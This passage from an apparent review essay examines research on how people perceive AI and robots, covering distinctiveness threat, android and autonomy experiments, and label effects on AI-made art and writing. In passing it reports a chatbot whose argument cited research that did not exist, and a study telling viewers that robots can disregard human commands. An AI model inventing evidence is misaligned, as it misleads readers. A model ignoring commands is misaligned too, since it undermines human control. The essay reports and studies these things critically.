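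Even a complete mediation would not have shown that the threat caused the concern. The researchers controlled which robots people saw, but not how much blurring each person perceived, so *b* is only a correlation. Other explanations could produce the same figures. An android might simply make people uneasy, as the "uncanny valley" hypothesis holds that almost-human figures do, and that feeling could raise their ratings on both sets of questions. The concern could also come first, since a student who has decided that an android could be used to fool people may then conclude that the line between humans and machines is getting thin.

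A mediator can also overlap with the outcome it is supposed to explain. In their first study, Ferrari and colleagues found that humanlike appearance accounted for the effect of robot type on perceived damage. But one of their three statements measuring appearance, "I think the robot looks too much like a human", is itself a complaint, and people who complain about a robot on one question will often complain about it on the next.

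A better test is to manipulate the threat itself and see whether concern changes with it. Xu and colleagues manipulated distinctiveness threat in another experiment, but they studied its effect on what people consider essential to humanity, not on how dangerous they think machines are. Neither the android studies nor the later robot experiments discussed here manipulated the threat to test its effect on perceived danger.

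### The replication, and robots with minds

Müller, Gao, Nijssen and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, repeated the android research in three studies with a total of 182 students, 153 of them women. In all three studies, including the last, which used new photographs, distinctiveness threat again mediated the link between robot type and perceived damage, this time completely. The pattern seems reliable, at least among young people looking at pictures, but replicating the correlation doesn't establish what causes it.

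Müller and colleagues also asked whether a robot blurs the line by seeming to have a mind. In two of the studies, students rated each robot's agency and experience (its capacity to feel). Comparing the three kinds of robot in pairs on each quality gave six tests per study. Only one test showed mediation in the first of these studies, which the researchers said could be chance, and three did in the second. They suggested that students may not have been able to imagine that a robot in a photograph really had a mind, or that the samples were too small to detect a weak effect.

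In the same two studies, students who credited a robot with more agency also tended to think it more damaging. The correlation was positive for all three kinds of robot in both studies and significant in four of the six cases, where it ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. If believing in a machine's agency makes people more worried, doubting it should make them less worried, as the argument linking discounting to low catastrophe estimates requires. The evidence is weak, though, because the correlations are modest, the samples are small, and people who already fear robots may be readier to believe that robots can think for themselves.

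### Robots that outperform people

Looks matter less to the debate about AI than ability does. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) varied both a robot's looks and its described ability. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some viewers saw an android modelled on its own engineer, and others saw NAO, a humanoid that was clearly not a person. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. The researchers told viewers either that the new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things.

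Viewers then rated how much robots in general threaten human identity and uniqueness. They separately rated how much robots threaten jobs, resources and safety, known as realistic threat. They also rated their support for robotics research from 1 to 10.

| Robot and claim | Identity threat (1 to 7) | Realistic threat (1 to 7) | Support for research (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.56 | 4.88 | 5.12 |
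| Android, can do the tasks | 3.87 | 4.33 | 5.94 |
| NAO, outperforms humans | 3.65 | 4.25 | 5.85 |
| NAO, can do the tasks | 3.74 | 4.49 | 5.21 |

The android that outperformed humans stood out on all three measures. Superior ability made no significant difference when the robot was NAO, and the android was no more threatening than NAO when the video made no comparison with humans. Contrary to what Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected, ability did not matter on its own.

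This is evidence against the idea that people feel less special each time a machine overtakes them at something. On these results, a machine can be better than people at chess and tennis without threatening human identity, as long as it still looks like a machine. But the comparison may have been too mild to reveal an effect. Every viewer heard that the robots could do the tasks, and the only difference was that some also heard that robots did them better than people. Computers had also been beating people at chess for years.

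Less familiar abilities may be more disturbing. Grundke's doctoral dissertation reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 people, on robots that can read human minds, which people can't do. Participants found these robots eerie and were less averse to robots that read emotions, which people do every day. The result suggests that a robot's abilities can unsettle people without a change in its appearance, though eeriness isn't the same as a threat to distinctiveness.

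Yogeeswaran and colleagues came close to testing whether threat makes people discount a machine's ability. In a pilot study, 85 people watched one of the two interviews and rated how capable the robot was. They thought the android and NAO were about equally good at physical tasks (5.66 and 5.71 out of 7) and mental ones (6.04 and 5.81). But the robots in the pilot only described what they could do and didn't claim to outdo humans. In the main experiment, the android was no more threatening than NAO when neither made that claim. Nobody rated the ability of the android that was said to outperform humans, the one people found threatening. Such a rating would have been hard to interpret anyway, since viewers knew what the robots could do only from the video.

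### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied the effect of robots' autonomy rather than their ability. Americans watched a video of robots performing tasks and were told either that the robots could disregard human commands or that they could only follow them. Those told that the robots could disregard commands saw robots in general as a greater identity threat and a greater realistic threat. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and opposed robotics research more strongly.

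Both kinds of threat mediated these reactions, but realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. That makes sense, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, which should concern even people who don't care about human uniqueness. The two kinds of threat are also hard to separate. In the experiment with NAO and the android, people's scores for identity threat and realistic threat correlated at 0.65, so an analysis may attribute the effect of one to the other.

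### AI without a body

The android studies and their replication depend entirely on appearance, and the 2016 video experiment found a threat only when the robot looked human. These findings don't apply directly to chatbots, which have no face or body. The autonomy experiment depends less on appearance, but its viewers still watched robots.

A machine may not need a physical body to seem threatening. *Does the Goal Matter?*, a study of how people mimic artificial faces, included a virtual agent that had no physical body but still had a face. Participants rated it as more threatening than a filmed robot, and not significantly more or less threatening than a physically present robot.

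Pauketat and colleagues also left out the face in their vignette experiments. People read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some versions described Corion as autonomous, able to switch itself on and choose its own goals, and some described it as sentient, able to feel pleasure and have moods. People then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for instance to future generations.

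Autonomy slightly raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience raised it in only one of three. In the first experiment, the text raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Autonomy didn't increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments, whereas the robot video had increased opposition to research.

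When the text specified both an AI's sentience and its autonomy, only autonomy affected perceived harm, as one would expect if people were mainly worried about losing control. Sentience raised perceived harm only when the text didn't mention autonomy, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that those readers may have assumed that a sentient AI would also govern itself. If people feared AI because it makes humans less special, sentience should have frightened them more than autonomy. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a paper on how people come to trust humanlike agents, explains that people expect machines to plan and carry out tasks but regard the ability to feel as a defining feature of humanity.

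Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived harm, not distinctiveness threat, so the sentient Corion may have blurred the line between humans and machines without seeming dangerous. That would still complicate the android research, in which robots that blurred this line more also seemed more dangerous. A machine might trouble people's sense of being human without changing their estimate of the risk.

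The best evidence that AI can threaten distinctiveness without a body comes from Xu and colleagues, who used almost the same three statements as the android research. Participants did not have to look at a lifelike face. Those who read that systems such as ChatGPT have a great deal of agency scored 5.10 for distinctiveness threat, compared with 4.09 for those who read that robots have little, a large gap for such experiments.

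Some of that gap may exist because people believed what they read. Someone who has been told that machines now think and communicate well has good reason to agree that machines and humans are becoming less different, whether or not they find the thought unwelcome. The two texts also named different machines, ChatGPT and a vacuum cleaner, and almost anyone would find ChatGPT more humanlike.

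## Changing views of what makes us human after reading about AI

Reading about AI can change how people view humans as well as machines. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people discussing the news seemed defensive to them and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin also recalled people saying after each advance that this was not real intelligence, "just mimicry and pattern matching".

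People who talk this way are judging the machine. But Santoro and Monin then ran five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, in which they mainly asked what people consider essential to being human.

### Twenty attributes and an article about trees

Santoro and Monin began by listing 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including doing computations, using logic and language, recognising faces and remembering things. The other ten, which they expected people to see as distinctively human, included having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral, having desires and feeling love.

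To check the list, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are on each attribute. The gap between humans and AI was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, which supported the sorting. But people rated humans as more capable on all 20 attributes, including doing computations, even though computers overtook people at arithmetic decades ago. This may be the clearest case of underrating AI in the whole project. It can't show a defensive motive, because the researchers had done nothing to make anyone feel threatened, and some people may have taken "computations" to include knowing which sums are worth doing.

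In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and another 400 or so read about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

The shift may have been small. An experiment with 400 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small. Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports the size of the shift.

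Later studies tested two other explanations. Reading about any nonhuman thing described in human terms might make people think harder about what humans are, or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Santoro and Monin ran a study on each possibility and concluded that neither accounted for the effect. In the last study, they told people only that AI was improving, without giving them an article, and ratings of the distinctive attributes still rose.

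Another, less emotional explanation is that reading about AI may lead people to compare humans with AI, which makes love and personality stand out as differences. Similarly, someone asked what is essential to being a bat would probably mention wings after reading about mice and fur after reading about birds, without feeling protective of bats. But logic separates humans from trees and not from AI, so if this explanation were right, people who read about AI should have considered logic less essential than those who read about trees did, and the study didn't find that difference.

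### Granting the ability and moving the boundary

The ratings of logic surprised Santoro and Monin too. They had predicted that people would play down the attributes humans share with AI, much as chess lost its standing after Deep Blue, but they found no sign of this. According to SPSP, people "only boosted" the attributes they assume AI can't yet emulate.

These readers changed their views of what makes us human, which they could do without discounting the machine's ability. The defensive talk about AlphaGo may well have included some denial of its competence, but the experiments measured changes in readers' views of humanity. Unlike in studies of label effects, no one judged a piece of AI's work.

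A tournament can settle whether a machine is better than people at chess, but there is no agreed way to test whether a machine is spiritual or feels happy. People who now see such attributes as what makes us human can therefore be confident that no announcement from an AI company will force them to change their view again.

Moving the boundary might still lower someone's catastrophe estimate even if they don't discount AI's ability. "Having desires" is on the distinctive list, and a person who comes to see desire as essentially human may conclude that an AI, however able, will never want anything and so will never turn against people. An accurate view of the AI's skill at mathematics or hacking wouldn't settle whether it needs desires in the human sense to do great harm. Santoro and Monin didn't ask about risk, so this route is only a possibility.

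### Social creativity

Moving the boundary is a case of what Tajfel and Turner called social creativity. Cha and colleagues looked for it a few years before Santoro and Monin did. A preliminary study by Cha's team found that the human champion's defeat at Go threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. The team then found that people prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than others to see attributes such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, and to see humans as superior to machines in those attributes. In a final study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened areas placed more value on the alternative attributes.

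The judgments of superiority come closer to discounting than anything in Santoro and Monin's main experiment, since they partly concern what machines can do. But these judgments can shift either because people think more of humans or because they think less of machines. They also concerned emotional responsiveness, not the skill at which the machine had just won, and a low opinion of machines' emotional responsiveness would not have been much of an underestimate in 2020.

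Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wondered whether people who now use such tools every day would still react this way. *Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this. In its four studies, drawing people's attention to generative AI still led them to stress the dimensions of mind that distinguish humans. The reaction was stronger in people high in anthropocentrism, the tendency to put humans at the centre of things.

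That last result is some evidence of a motive, because people who care more about human standing should defend it more strongly. It also fits the earlier finding that only people who identified strongly with their group reacted against a similar group. But anthropocentric people may instead have more beliefs about human specialness that come to mind when someone mentions AI.

### Does thinking come to seem less important?

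Xu and colleagues reported the devaluation that Santoro and Monin had expected but not found. They ran three experiments with a total of 920 Chinese participants. In the first, 80 people read the text that describes robots as having a great deal of agency, 80 read the one that describes them as having little, and 80 read nothing. All three groups then rated how essential seven capacities, such as planning, communication and thought, are for humans. The average rating was 4.65 out of 7 in the high-agency group, 5.01 in the group that read nothing and 5.20 in the low-agency group.

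People seem to have believed what they read. The high-agency group rated robots' agency at 5.18 out of 7, compared with 4.41 among those who had read nothing. People might have resisted the text if the threat had made them deny machine ability, but on the whole they didn't. However, they had only the researchers' claims to go on, so the rating can't be compared with how well any robot performs.

The wording of the question casts doubt on the devaluation. Xu and colleagues asked which capacities "are more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may give ratings closer to the middle because these capacities now seem essential to robots, while still thinking them just as essential to humans as before. All three averages also stayed on the human side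 of the midpoint. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone, which may be why they found no decline.

Xu and colleagues have a different explanation. They point out that earlier studies used features such as computation and detecting sounds, which people have long seen as shared by humans and machines, so ratings of their importance may have been low from the start. That may be right for some items, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included language, logic and communication, which few people would have called unimportant to being human.

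The third experiment is the most useful because it manipulated the threat. All 330 participants read about advances in robots' agency. Half then read that robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency like ours. The other half read that it isn't enough, because the mechanisms behind the behaviour are fundamentally different in robots and humans. Distinctiveness threat averaged 5.66 in the first group and 4.02 in the second, a very large difference. Ratings of agency's importance differed much less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the threat had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about three times in a hundred.

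The paragraph about mechanisms is very close to the argument that AI only imitates. On this view, AI produces the behaviour, but the behaviour isn't the real thing, as Cave argued about ChatGPT's song. People who read this paragraph felt the line between humans and machines blurring far less than people who read the opposite, so a person who wanted reassurance could plausibly get it from this argument. That doesn't show that anyone accepts the argument for that reason, and it could be both comforting and true. Every group read one of the two paragraphs, so we also can't tell how much of the difference came from one text reassuring people and how much from the other alarming them.

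In the second and third experiments, Xu and colleagues also asked about experience, the capacity to feel, and its importance didn't change. Santoro and Monin found the reverse pattern, in which distinctively human attributes became more important and those shared with AI didn't change. In both cases, feeling became more important relative to thinking as a mark of being human.

### Machines that seem to feel

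Some studies found that people gave up part of their claim to human uniqueness instead of basing it on different qualities. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) had people rate their own agency (thinking) and experience (feeling), and how uniquely human these qualities are, before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, people rated their own agency and experience higher but considered both less uniquely human. In the other experiments, people had instead turned to feeling as what sets humans apart.

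Kim and McGill (2024) found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that machines that seem emotionally capable can lower people's opinion of other humans. In one experiment, 280 people read one of two articles about AI. One described AI as so good with emotions that it could "feel" them, and the other described its empathy as simulated and full of errors. Participants then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who had read about emotionally skilled AI rated it 41 on average and the stranger 78. Those who had read the other article rated AI 27 and the stranger 83.

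Behaviour changed too. The same people read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether to enter a draw for a $25 gift card from Amazon or Costco. Among those who had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In another experiment, people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff. Half of those who had read about a virtual assistant that summarises a customer's details donated, compared with 37% of those who had read about one that adapts its tone to the customer's emotions.

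Kim and McGill attribute this to assimilation. After thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because they include that politician in their idea of the group. In the same way, people may include a machine that seems to have feelings in their idea of humanity. They still think the machine has less of a mind than a person does, so including it lowers their view of people in general. Kim and McGill call this effect assimilation-induced dehumanization.

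Intelligence alone didn't have this effect. In a third experiment, 651 people read about one of three medical programs and then rated people in general on a seven-point scale of dehumanization, where a higher score means seeing less humanity in them. The average was 3.12 after reading about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, 2.92 after a program that makes complex diagnoses, and 2.86 after one that summarizes surveys. The average for the therapist was significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

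Telling people that a machine had superhuman abilities reversed the effect. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Dancing made the robot seem to have more of a mind. Some participants also read that it could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray light.

| Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | Ordinary abilities | Superhuman vision |
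|---|---|---|
| Dancing robot | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour robot | 2.99 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human than the parkour robot did when it had ordinary abilities, but more human when it had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill argue that people don't include such an alien machine in their picture of humanity, and instead use it as a standard of comparison. But X-ray vision is a sense humans lack entirely. A system that is better than people at mathematics or conversation does something people also do, so it may not seem alien in the same way.

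These results are hard to explain as a defence of human distinctiveness. People who feel their group is threatened should rate it more highly, but these participants rated other humans lower. The pattern held when Kim and McGill accounted for how threatened participants felt by Atlas. The differences are modest, and every group's average stayed below the midpoint of the dehumanization scale. Kim and McGill left out androids to keep the focus on minds rather than bodies. They suggest that robots that look very human might threaten people enough to make them insist on the humanity of others.

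### What could reconcile the findings

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, Jacobs and colleagues asked how unique it is to humans, and Kim and McGill asked how much of it other people have. The answer to one question can change without changing the others. A heart, for example, is essential to a human body, but every mammal has one. Someone who reads a thoughtful answer from a language model can sensibly conclude that thinking is less unique to humans than they thought, and still consider it essential.

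Which traits a machine leaves unique to humans probably also matters. A program that plays Go doesn't seem to feel, so people can still claim feeling as distinctively human. According to the Sentience Institute, 975 people rated 26 entities for *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), and rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They rated the agency of AI systems between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. Ants can't write essays, so people may have been rating what a thing does on its own initiative rather than its ability. A machine that seems to feel undermines the claim that feeling is distinctively human, and Kim and McGill found dehumanization only with such machines. The language model's answers may have affected Jacobs and colleagues' participants similarly if the answers seemed to express feelings.

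People may also treat their own humanity differently from everyone else's. Jacobs and colleagues found that people raised their opinion of their own minds, while Kim and McGill found that people lowered their opinion of strangers and customer service staff. Kim and McGill had suggested people might be more motivated to uphold their own humanity than other people's. If so, the defence protects the self more than the species, which fits poorly with a theory about belonging to the human group.

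Researchers could test these explanations in a single experiment. They would vary how well a machine seems to think and how much it seems to feel, then ask the same people which traits are essential to being human, which are unique to humans, and how they see themselves and strangers. To detect discounting, they would also have to ask how well the machine does a task on which its real score is known.

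If the explanation based on retreat is right, people will have fewer attributes they can confidently claim as uniquely human over the next few years, as AI systems become more convincing at humour, personality and affection. Xu and colleagues expect that social creativity may stop working if robots can fully emulate human characteristics, and that people may turn to hostility and resistance. People who react that way would have little reason to call the machines weak, and their catastrophe estimates might well rise.

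## The same work judged as human-made or machine-made

Researchers use label experiments to test whether people underrate a machine's work. They show everyone the same poem or painting, tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. Since the work is identical, the difference in ratings, called the label effect, must come from what people believe about its maker. Researchers don't have to settle how good the work is, which was the obstacle to judging Nick Cave's verdict on ChatGPT's song.

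### Paintings

In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues argued that people regard artistic creativity as one of the last uniquely human abilities, so machines that paint or compose threaten their worldview. In four experiments with a total of 1,708 people, participants liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues concluded that marking down AI art appears to serve a "shaken anthropocentric worldview".

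The link between judging AI-made work less creative and believing that only humans can be creative is their best evidence for a motive, but it has a simpler explanation. That belief is already an opinion about what AI can do, so anyone who sincerely holds it will call a painting less creative on learning that AI made it, whether or not the news upsets them.

In a study at East China Normal University, *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 60 students rate 80 AI-made paintings. Half carried the label "Created by AI" and half an invented painter's name. The students rated the supposedly human paintings higher for creativity (by 0.63 standard deviations), liking (0.73), delicacy, or how refined the painting looked (0.81), and aesthetic value (0.92). Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Because each painting kept the same label throughout, the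 comparison depends on the two sets being similar in quality. In a pilot study, 62 people who rated the paintings without labels had scored the two sets almost equally.

In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, another 60 students also saw paintings credited to "SuperPainter", an imaginary AI that had cost 500 million yuan to develop and took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. The students rated these above an ordinary AI's paintings and below humans' on everything except liking, where the two AIs didn't differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues think people reward effort, but the description makes SuperPainter sound like a better painter, so the students may just have expected more of it. Either way, they gave the more impressive machine higher marks, while someone who discounts machines because they are getting too good should have been tempted to mark it lower.

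A label can also change how people look at a picture. In a fourth experiment, with 85 students, the researchers tried but failed to direct some people's attention to emotion and others' to technique. However, students focused more on emotion when they thought a human had painted the picture, and this focus was associated with higher ratings. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that some people may actually get less out of a painting they think a machine made because they look for less in it.

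The label made no significant difference when 102 students judged ideas instead of art. They rated proposed uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, for novelty and usefulness. For usefulness, the data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. For novelty, the ratio was less than two, which is very weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people care less about a human touch in science. The students were also comparing AI with earlier study participants, who were weaker competition than painters.

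### Stories and poems

The largest set of label experiments concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. People rated poems and stories lower when they believed an AI had written or helped write them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

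That effect is small enough for a single experiment to miss easily. In March 2023, the same three researchers had reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI's role made no meaningful difference. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also found no reliable effect on ratings of very short stories. They divided 254 participants among an AI label, a human label and no label, which is too few people to reliably detect a drop of this size.

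Raj and colleagues tried many ways of shrinking the penalty, and none worked reliably. It appeared even for prize-winning stories by human authors when they told some of the 1,572 readers that AI had written them. In another experiment, they asked some people to judge a piece on its artistry and others on its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty was about the same. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people drop the bias when they think objectively. Nor does the finding in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) that disclosing AI assistance lowered quality ratings for argumentative essays as well as stories.

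### Judges with no human pride to protect

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

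| Share choosing the AI's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions to Queneau's. This preference disappeared when the labels were correct and grew when swapped labels credited GPT-4's passages to Queneau. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect Queneau's reputation, since the human label named him.

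Among the AI models the gap was 34.3 points, two and a half times the gap among human judges. A language model has no membership of the human group to defend, so a judge can evidently mark down AI work without that motive. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice from their training text. If so, the models may be copying judgments that people first made defensively, and the result can't be used to explain why people mark down AI work. Even so, the result makes a label effect very weak evidence of wounded pride.

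A judge with no motive at all could produce the effect just by using the label as information. Suppose a reader isn't sure how good a poem is, and combines an impression of the poem with what they expect from its author:

rating = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation

Here *w* is how far the reader trusts the impression, from 0 to 1. Say the poem strikes the reader as a 6 out of 10, the reader expects a 6 from human poets and a 4 from AI, and *w* is one half. The poem gets 6 under a human label and 5 under an AI label. In general:

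label effect = (1 − w) × (expectation for humans − expectation for AI)

The effect should therefore be largest where quality is hard to judge and people expect much less of AI than of people. It should disappear where they expect about the same of both, which may have happened with the uses for resin.

Whether such a reader is making a mistake depends on where the expectation came from. Someone who had read a lot of bad AI poetry by early 2023 had some reason to expect more of it. Relying on that experience isn't capability discounting, because the rating is no lower than the evidence supports. The reader would be discounting if they kept the old expectation after AI poetry had improved.

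### Arguments, and overrating the machine

If expectations drive the ratings, people who think highly of AI should make mistakes in its favour. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, looked for mistakes both for and against AI. They gave 129 students in Shenzhen two passages arguing about why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by a Baidu chatbot and the other by a student. The passages were unlabelled, but about nine in ten readers correctly guessed which was the AI's.

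The AI's passage was clearly organised but cited research that didn't exist. The student's was lively and full of familiar examples, but opinionated and poorly reasoned. Just over half of the readers rated the student's argument higher, and about a quarter preferred the AI's. One student reader wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Those who preferred the student's argument tended to overlook the structure of the AI's and to mistake smooth prose for logic. Those who rated the AI's at least as highly took its invented studies for real evidence and generally had a better opinion of AI.

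Prior belief can explain why someone would credit a machine with evidence it had made up, and it can also explain the opposite mistake. A wish to protect human distinctiveness can't explain the first mistake. Cun and colleagues trace the bias to anthropocentrism, but their results don't require that explanation.

The study is weaker than a true label experiment. The two passages were different, so a reader who preferred one may have been right that it was better. Readers also gave their opinion of AI writing after rating the passages, so the quality of the sample could have shaped that opinion. In a follow-up with a questionnaire, Cun and colleagues found that ratings were statistically related to beliefs about AI's logic. But in their published averages, people who rated the AI's passage higher had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 out of 6) than those who rated it lower (3.76).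 This is the opposite of their conclusion, unless the columns are mislabelled.

### How a low opinion can survive good work

Outside the laboratory, art often comes without a label, and people have to guess who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a 2024 test by the blog Astral Codex Ten in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. AI had made 26 of the pictures, and the median score was 60%, only a little better than guessing.

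The test also asked people to name their favourite picture. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between people and between pictures. This held for all 50 pictures, and it was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

The link between liking a picture and thinking a human painted it could run in either direction. The test asked for a favourite only at the end, so some people could have chosen from the pictures they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of calling the poem human, even though the AI poems had higher ratings overall. Because the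 ratings came first, it is harder to argue that the guesses influenced them, though people may have started guessing who the author was while reading.

Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, compared with 60% among its greatest admirers. In every opinion group, at least a third of people chose an AI-made favourite that they thought a human had made.

This could keep people's opinion of AI art low without any defensive motive. If they credit the AI pictures they love to humans, the pictures they recognise as AI-made will mostly be ones they didn't care for. Their low opinion will then seem to fit all the AI art they have knowingly seen, and they will apply it to the next picture labelled as AI. Chen and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time, so they haven't shown that this happens, but an honest judge could easily end up with an outdated expectation this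 way.

### Less valuable, or less able?

A buyer who pays more for a hand-carved chair doesn't think the factory's machines are bad at making chairs. Similarly, people who learn that AI wrote a poem can value the poem less without thinking less of the AI's ability. They may care whether a real person went through what the poem describes.

Many of these experiments measured this kind of value, at least in part. Awe and liking depend on what a work means to someone. In the story experiments, authenticity was the explanation that held up every time Raj and colleagues tested it. Once they accounted for how authentic a story seemed, the AI label no longer lowered its rating. Creativity ratings could reflect either this kind of value or a judgment of ability, because a person who thinks creativity requires intention can call an AI's painting uncreative and still expect the AI to paint anything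 on request.

Other measures come closer to ability. The label changed people's answers when they were asked which passage better matched the style, which is a question about skill. The students in Shanghai also marked down delicacy, which is a matter of execution. Raj and colleagues found that readers credited an AI author with less cognitive and emotional capability than a human author of the same story, and in several experiments this statistically accounted for the penalty. People do seem to rate an AI author as less able, but the penalty on a story's appeal doesn't measure how much less able they think it is.

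Some measures combine beliefs about a worker's ability with people's comfort and willingness to use the service. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, told people about a future shop worker that was either a human or a robot able to do everything human employees can do. The robot scored 5.27 out of 10 and the human 6.83. But the score averaged answers about whether the worker would give effective service, whether people would feel comfortable in the shop, and whether they would go there, so someone who fully believed in the robot's skill could still have given it a low score.

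Only doubts about what machines can do bear directly on the argument that discounting their ability lowers estimates of AI catastrophe. A reader who is never moved by AI poems may still expect AI to be very good at breaking into computer networks. Whether people act on a machine's advice is also a separate question, and they may follow directions from a system whose poetry they despise.

### Separating motive from prior belief

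In their third experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the threat from AI, which could in principle reveal a motive. They asked 120 students to choose the better painting from each of 40 pairs, one labelled as the work of a company's artists and the other as AI's. Half the students read that the company might buy the AI to lighten its artists' workload. The others read that the AI might replace the artists if it performed well. Students who read about replacement chose the AI's paintings less often on every question. The difference ranged from 0.48 standard deviations for aesthetic value to 1.26 for preference.

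Zhang and colleagues call this an effect of "existential threat", by which they mean the prospect of AI replacing people, not human extinction. But students were told in the instructions that they were doing a user evaluation for the company. In one group, choosing the AI's painting could help put an artist out of work, and in the other it could make an artist's job easier. Students who sympathised with the artists therefore had a reason to vote differently depending on their group, whatever they thought of the paintings. The threat was also to other people's jobs, so it was a realistic threat, not one to human distinctiveness.

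Raj and colleagues have better evidence on distinctiveness, and it mostly goes against the theory. If AI writing threatens people by blurring the line between humans and machines, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture should increase the penalty. This happened in one experiment with 864 people, but not in two follow-ups with about 900 people each, one of which described the AI in even more human terms. Both follow-ups also measured how much people felt AI threatened their identity, and those feelings did not account for the penalty.

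They also had some people read about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities before judging a story, while others read about quantum computing or judged the story first. The penalty stayed about the same. If the prior-belief explanation is right, reading that AI is impressive should shrink the penalty by raising people's expectations of its stories. But it could also make people feel more threatened, as Xu and colleagues' texts about capable machines did, which would enlarge the penalty. So although the result looks like a problem for the prior-belief explanation, the two effects could have cancelled out.

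A better experiment would vary the threat to human distinctiveness without changing what participants know about AI. Half of them would first write about something that makes them proud of humanity. Everyone would then see the same record of how well an AI performs a task, followed by the same piece of its work with the same label. If people mark AI down to protect human distinctiveness, the writing exercise should make them do so less. If they mark it down because they expect poor work, the exercise should make no difference. The task would again need a known score, and the researchers could pay participants for accuracy to discourage them from using their ratings as a protest.

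None of these experiments does all of this, but De Freitas and colleagues come closest. Their 519 participants all read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group read nothing more, one read that the robots eventually wear out and die, and one read that people send them to die in radioactive mines. All three groups then rated how well the robots would understand harm to themselves. The average was 40 out of 100 for the robots in the mines, compared with 47 and 49 in the other two groups. People apparently rated the robots' minds lower when doing so made it easier to accept what was happening to them.

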